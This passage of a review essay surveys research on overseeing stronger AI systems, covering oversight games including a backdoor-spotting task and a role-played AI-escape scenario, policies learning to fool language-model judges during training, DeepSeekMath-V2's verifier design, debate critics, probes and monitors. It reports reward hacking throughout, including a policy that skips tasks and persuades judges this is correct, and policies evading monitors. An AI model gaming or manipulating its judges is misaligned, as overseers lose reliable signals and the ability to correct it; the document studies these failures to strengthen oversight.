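The researchers distinguished skill at a particular game from general capability, which they measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In their model, a player's rating at a game stays flat until the player is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra capability no longer helps. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model with a general capability rating 400 points higher than the overseer's, using the best number of intermediate steps.

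| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour that another model put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

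The fitted lines are more informative than these percentages. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents gained almost nothing, so the overseer's ability mattered more than the gap between overseer and opponent. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from added capability than overseers did, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working backdoors were no better hidden.

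Engels and colleagues also analysed a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general capability, and an overseer has an advantage of A points over an equally capable opponent. If the chain takes n equal steps to reach a model D points more capable than the first overseer, each overseer faces a deficit of D/n − A points.

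With D = 1,000 and A = 600, a single step leaves a deficit of 400 points and succeeds 9% of the time. With five steps, each step has a lead of 400 points and succeeds 91% of the time, so all five succeed 62% of the time. If A is zero, a single step succeeds 0.3% of the time, and adding steps makes this worse because every step must succeed. Keeping overseer and policy close in capability therefore helps only if the task favours the overseer.

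These estimates treat the steps as independent, although one failure could make the next more likely. The researchers also prompted models to act as adversaries rather than training them to do so. A policy in training gets many thousands of attempts against the same judge, so an exploit that rarely works at first can become the policy's usual behaviour.

### The gap or the judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the capability gap or the judge's quality matters more during training. Two policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems. In each of the 12 policy-judge pairs, the judge was a frozen language model that rewarded solutions it considered correct, without seeing the true answers.

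The table shows the seven judges paired with the smaller policy, which began with 33% accuracy. The second column gives the probability that, before training, the judge scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The third estimates, among wrong solutions the judge would initially have rejected, how many it accepted late in training.

| Judge | Correct solution scored higher | Newly accepted wrong solutions | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
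|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 74.0% | 98% | 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 84.4% | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 88.5% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 76.2% | 83% | 11% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 84.2% | 67% | 30% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 75.9% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 82.9% | 85% | 21% |

Within each model family, the larger judge resisted exploitation better, but judges of similar size from different families differed widely. Even the best judge, about 15 times the policy's size, accepted 47% of wrong solutions late in training, up from 16% at the start. No policy became clearly more accurate under any judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about five percentage points, while the smaller policy still showed no clear gain.

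In one planned comparison, a policy fooled its judge sooner when the judge had the larger size advantage. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was 6.3 times the size of the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter one was 4.9 times the size of the larger policy, but the smaller policy fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the size gap determined how quickly a policy learns to fool its judge.

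Across all 12 pairs, policies tended to end up hacking less when their judge was initially better at telling right from wrong (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation between hacking and the gap was −0.30, which could be chance, but Wang acknowledges that 12 pairs are too few to rule out an effect. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well, so the experiment provides little evidence about a policy far ahead of its judge.

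A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't fully predict how well it will work during training, as the Cooper experiment showed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared four large language models that watched for reward hacking during training. All four were about equally accurate on a test set beforehand, but the more capable ones tended to stay more accurate during training, which led to less reward hacking and better final performance.

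Making the judge larger may only delay reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained policies against judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that scored replies without reasoning first. Larger judges generally delayed the hacking and allowed higher peak performance, but every policy was severely hacking its judge by the end of training.

### When checking is easier than producing

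An overseer can be less capable than the system it oversees if checking an output is easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. Similarly, a reader can reject a proof by finding one broken step, without knowing how to prove the theorem.

Language models don't automatically have this advantage. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only to get final answers right often accept proofs with obvious flaws. A model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found mistakes.

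How capable the overseer must be also depends on the question it is asked. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked a judge whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. Finding a flaw in the reasoning doesn't settle that, because a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which makes checking an answer as hard as producing one. Judging whether the argument is valid would often be easier.

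A common proposal is for a weaker but trusted AI system to check a small sample of a stronger system's decisions, taking more time over each. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that the advantage of checking only a sample could disappear if the stronger system keeps learning as it works. If that system has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, each decision depends on what it learned in that time. The overseer would have to learn the same things before it could judge even one decision, so checking 0.1% of them would be hardly easier than redoing the whole project. Byrnes adds that learning those things could change the overseer's motives, so people might have less reason to trust it afterwards.

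This objection is weaker for a short reply that contains everything the judge needs. It applies more to agents that work on long projects and to advice whose effects take years to appear.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a language model from DeepSeek that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. DeepSeek trained a verifier along with the proof generator and took several steps to keep the verifier useful as the generator improved.

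The researchers first collected 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians score model-written proofs for a sample of them. A complete proof scored 1, one with minor errors scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The verifier learned to describe any flaws and predict the score. Its reward was one minus the gap between its score and the expert's, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right score while describing made-up flaws.

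To prevent this, Shao and colleagues used experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier no longer gained reward by inventing flaws. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so the rise alone doesn't rule out that the verifier had learned to exploit the meta-verifier.

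The generator's reward also favours honesty about mistakes. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward, and the score for the generator's assessment of its own proof counts for 24%. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the reward is 0 when the self-assessment rates the proof as perfect, but can be 0.24 when it correctly describes the flaws. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 1.

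As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find in one attempt, so Shao and colleagues used more computation to check each new proof. The verifier writes many separate analyses of the proof. Whenever one reports a flaw, the meta-verifier examines the claim several times, and a majority vote decides whether the flaw is genuine. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof scores 1. Unclear cases are sent to human experts or dropped from the dataset. The resulting labels are then used to train a better verifier.

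How much repeated checking helps depends on how likely a single analysis is to catch the flaw. If each analysis has a 10% chance of catching a real flaw, 64 independent analyses all miss it only 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they all miss it 53% of the time. If the verifier never recognises that kind of flaw, extra analyses don't help.

Repeating the analysis also produces more false alarms. If each analysis reports a nonexistent flaw 5% of the time, 64 analyses will raise at least one false objection to 96% of correct proofs. The meta-verifier is therefore essential to check these objections. Its task is easier than the verifier's because it examines a specific claim instead of searching the whole proof.

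In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and in quality checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Human experts also graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Every proof the experts marked as complete had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks.

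The verifier and generator were also close in capability, since each round's generator started as a copy of that round's verifier. The verifier had an advantage because it used more computation and because checking is easier than generating. But the method depends on mathematicians agreeing about what counts as a flaw. In a field without such agreement, running more analyses could just repeat the verifier's own biases.

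### Substitutes for capability

A judge can also get help from the policy. Kenton and colleagues trained one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models both as a generator, which solved a mathematics problem, and as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A smaller, frozen model then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

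Without the critic, the policy quickly learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% before falling. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because developers without true answers can't tell when to stop training. A critic that didn't train alongside the generator gave no benefit.

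The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it faster. When the generator was allowed to answer the critic, accuracy recovered almost to the level the stronger judge reached with only a critic, so an extra round of argument can partly make up for a weaker judge.

But the critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote long objections and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, even though some real errors may take longer to explain. They also trained a critic with access to the true answers and rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. This critic improved only slowly, so a judge can limit how much a good critic helps.

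Giving a judge more time to reason has mixed results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained 8-billion-parameter judges that wrote an average of 43 tokens, 200 tokens or 982 tokens of reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, the judges' agreement with a much larger "gold" judge rose from 80 to 86 to 89 on a 100-point scale. Policies trained with the judges that reasoned longest also scored best with the gold judge.

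Longer reasoning may not have stopped the hacking, despite those high scores. The researchers read the outputs of one high-scoring policy and found that it avoided the tasks and persuaded judges that this was the right response. The policy had 8 billion parameters and was trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, but its tricks also worked on two much more capable judges, the 120-billion-parameter gold judge and GPT-4.1.

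A tool can fully replace the overseer's capability on the part of a task it covers. In one of Wang's examples, the best judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A calculator would have caught this. But in samples of wrong solutions that three judges had accepted, only 31 of 120 contained such arithmetic slips. A written rubric is a weaker tool, because the judge still has to apply it. Rubrics written by the gold judge raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 88 to 90, but policies trained with that judge still hacked it.

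Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Wang tested a Llama judge that had played no part in training on wrong solutions that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges. By the earlier measure, these solutions fooled the Llama judge between 7% and 36% of the time, so a second judge from another family would have caught many of them. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found some evidence that learning to evade one monitor can also help a policy evade others.

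Suppose three judges each miss 20% of exploits. If their mistakes are independent, 0.8% of exploits get past all three. If they share a blind spot that covers 5% of exploits, at least 5% get past, and training then concentrates on those. The panel of evaluators in the RLME experiment failed in a similar way.

**Internal states.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, so it can pick up information that the text doesn't reveal. It needn't be as capable as the policy, because the policy has already done the computation that the probe reads. But as with R2M's hidden states, training can change what the probe reads. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* measured this drift and found less of it where the monitor's signal was more dominant in the reward. A probe that works before training therefore needs to be retested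 during training on correctly labelled examples.

### Noticing exploits and deciding what to change

Some exploits leave traces that a simple program could detect. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became more superficial. An alarm on verdict length would have warned the developers without having to evaluate any mathematics.

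Wang's study shows the limits of such alarms. With the one judge smaller than its policy, the wrong solutions that fooled it looked like fluent, ordinary mathematics and averaged 186 tokens, while the others averaged 183. Catching exploits like these requires either a sample of known answers or a critic that can follow the work. Critics that didn't train with the generator failed, which suggests that the critic also has to keep up with the policy. The case for an overseer nearly as capable as the policy is strongest for these exploits, but it applies to the system that searches for faults, and a different system can make the final decision.

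Whether to change the reward function is partly a question of values. A more capable overseer can better predict the effects of a change, but prediction alone can't settle whether a system should influence Bob or Diana, whose scores are identical. People less capable than the policy can still make that choice if someone shows them the behaviour and its likely effects in a form they can understand. They also need the power to act on their judgment, which OpenAI's expert testers lacked before the GPT-4o update.
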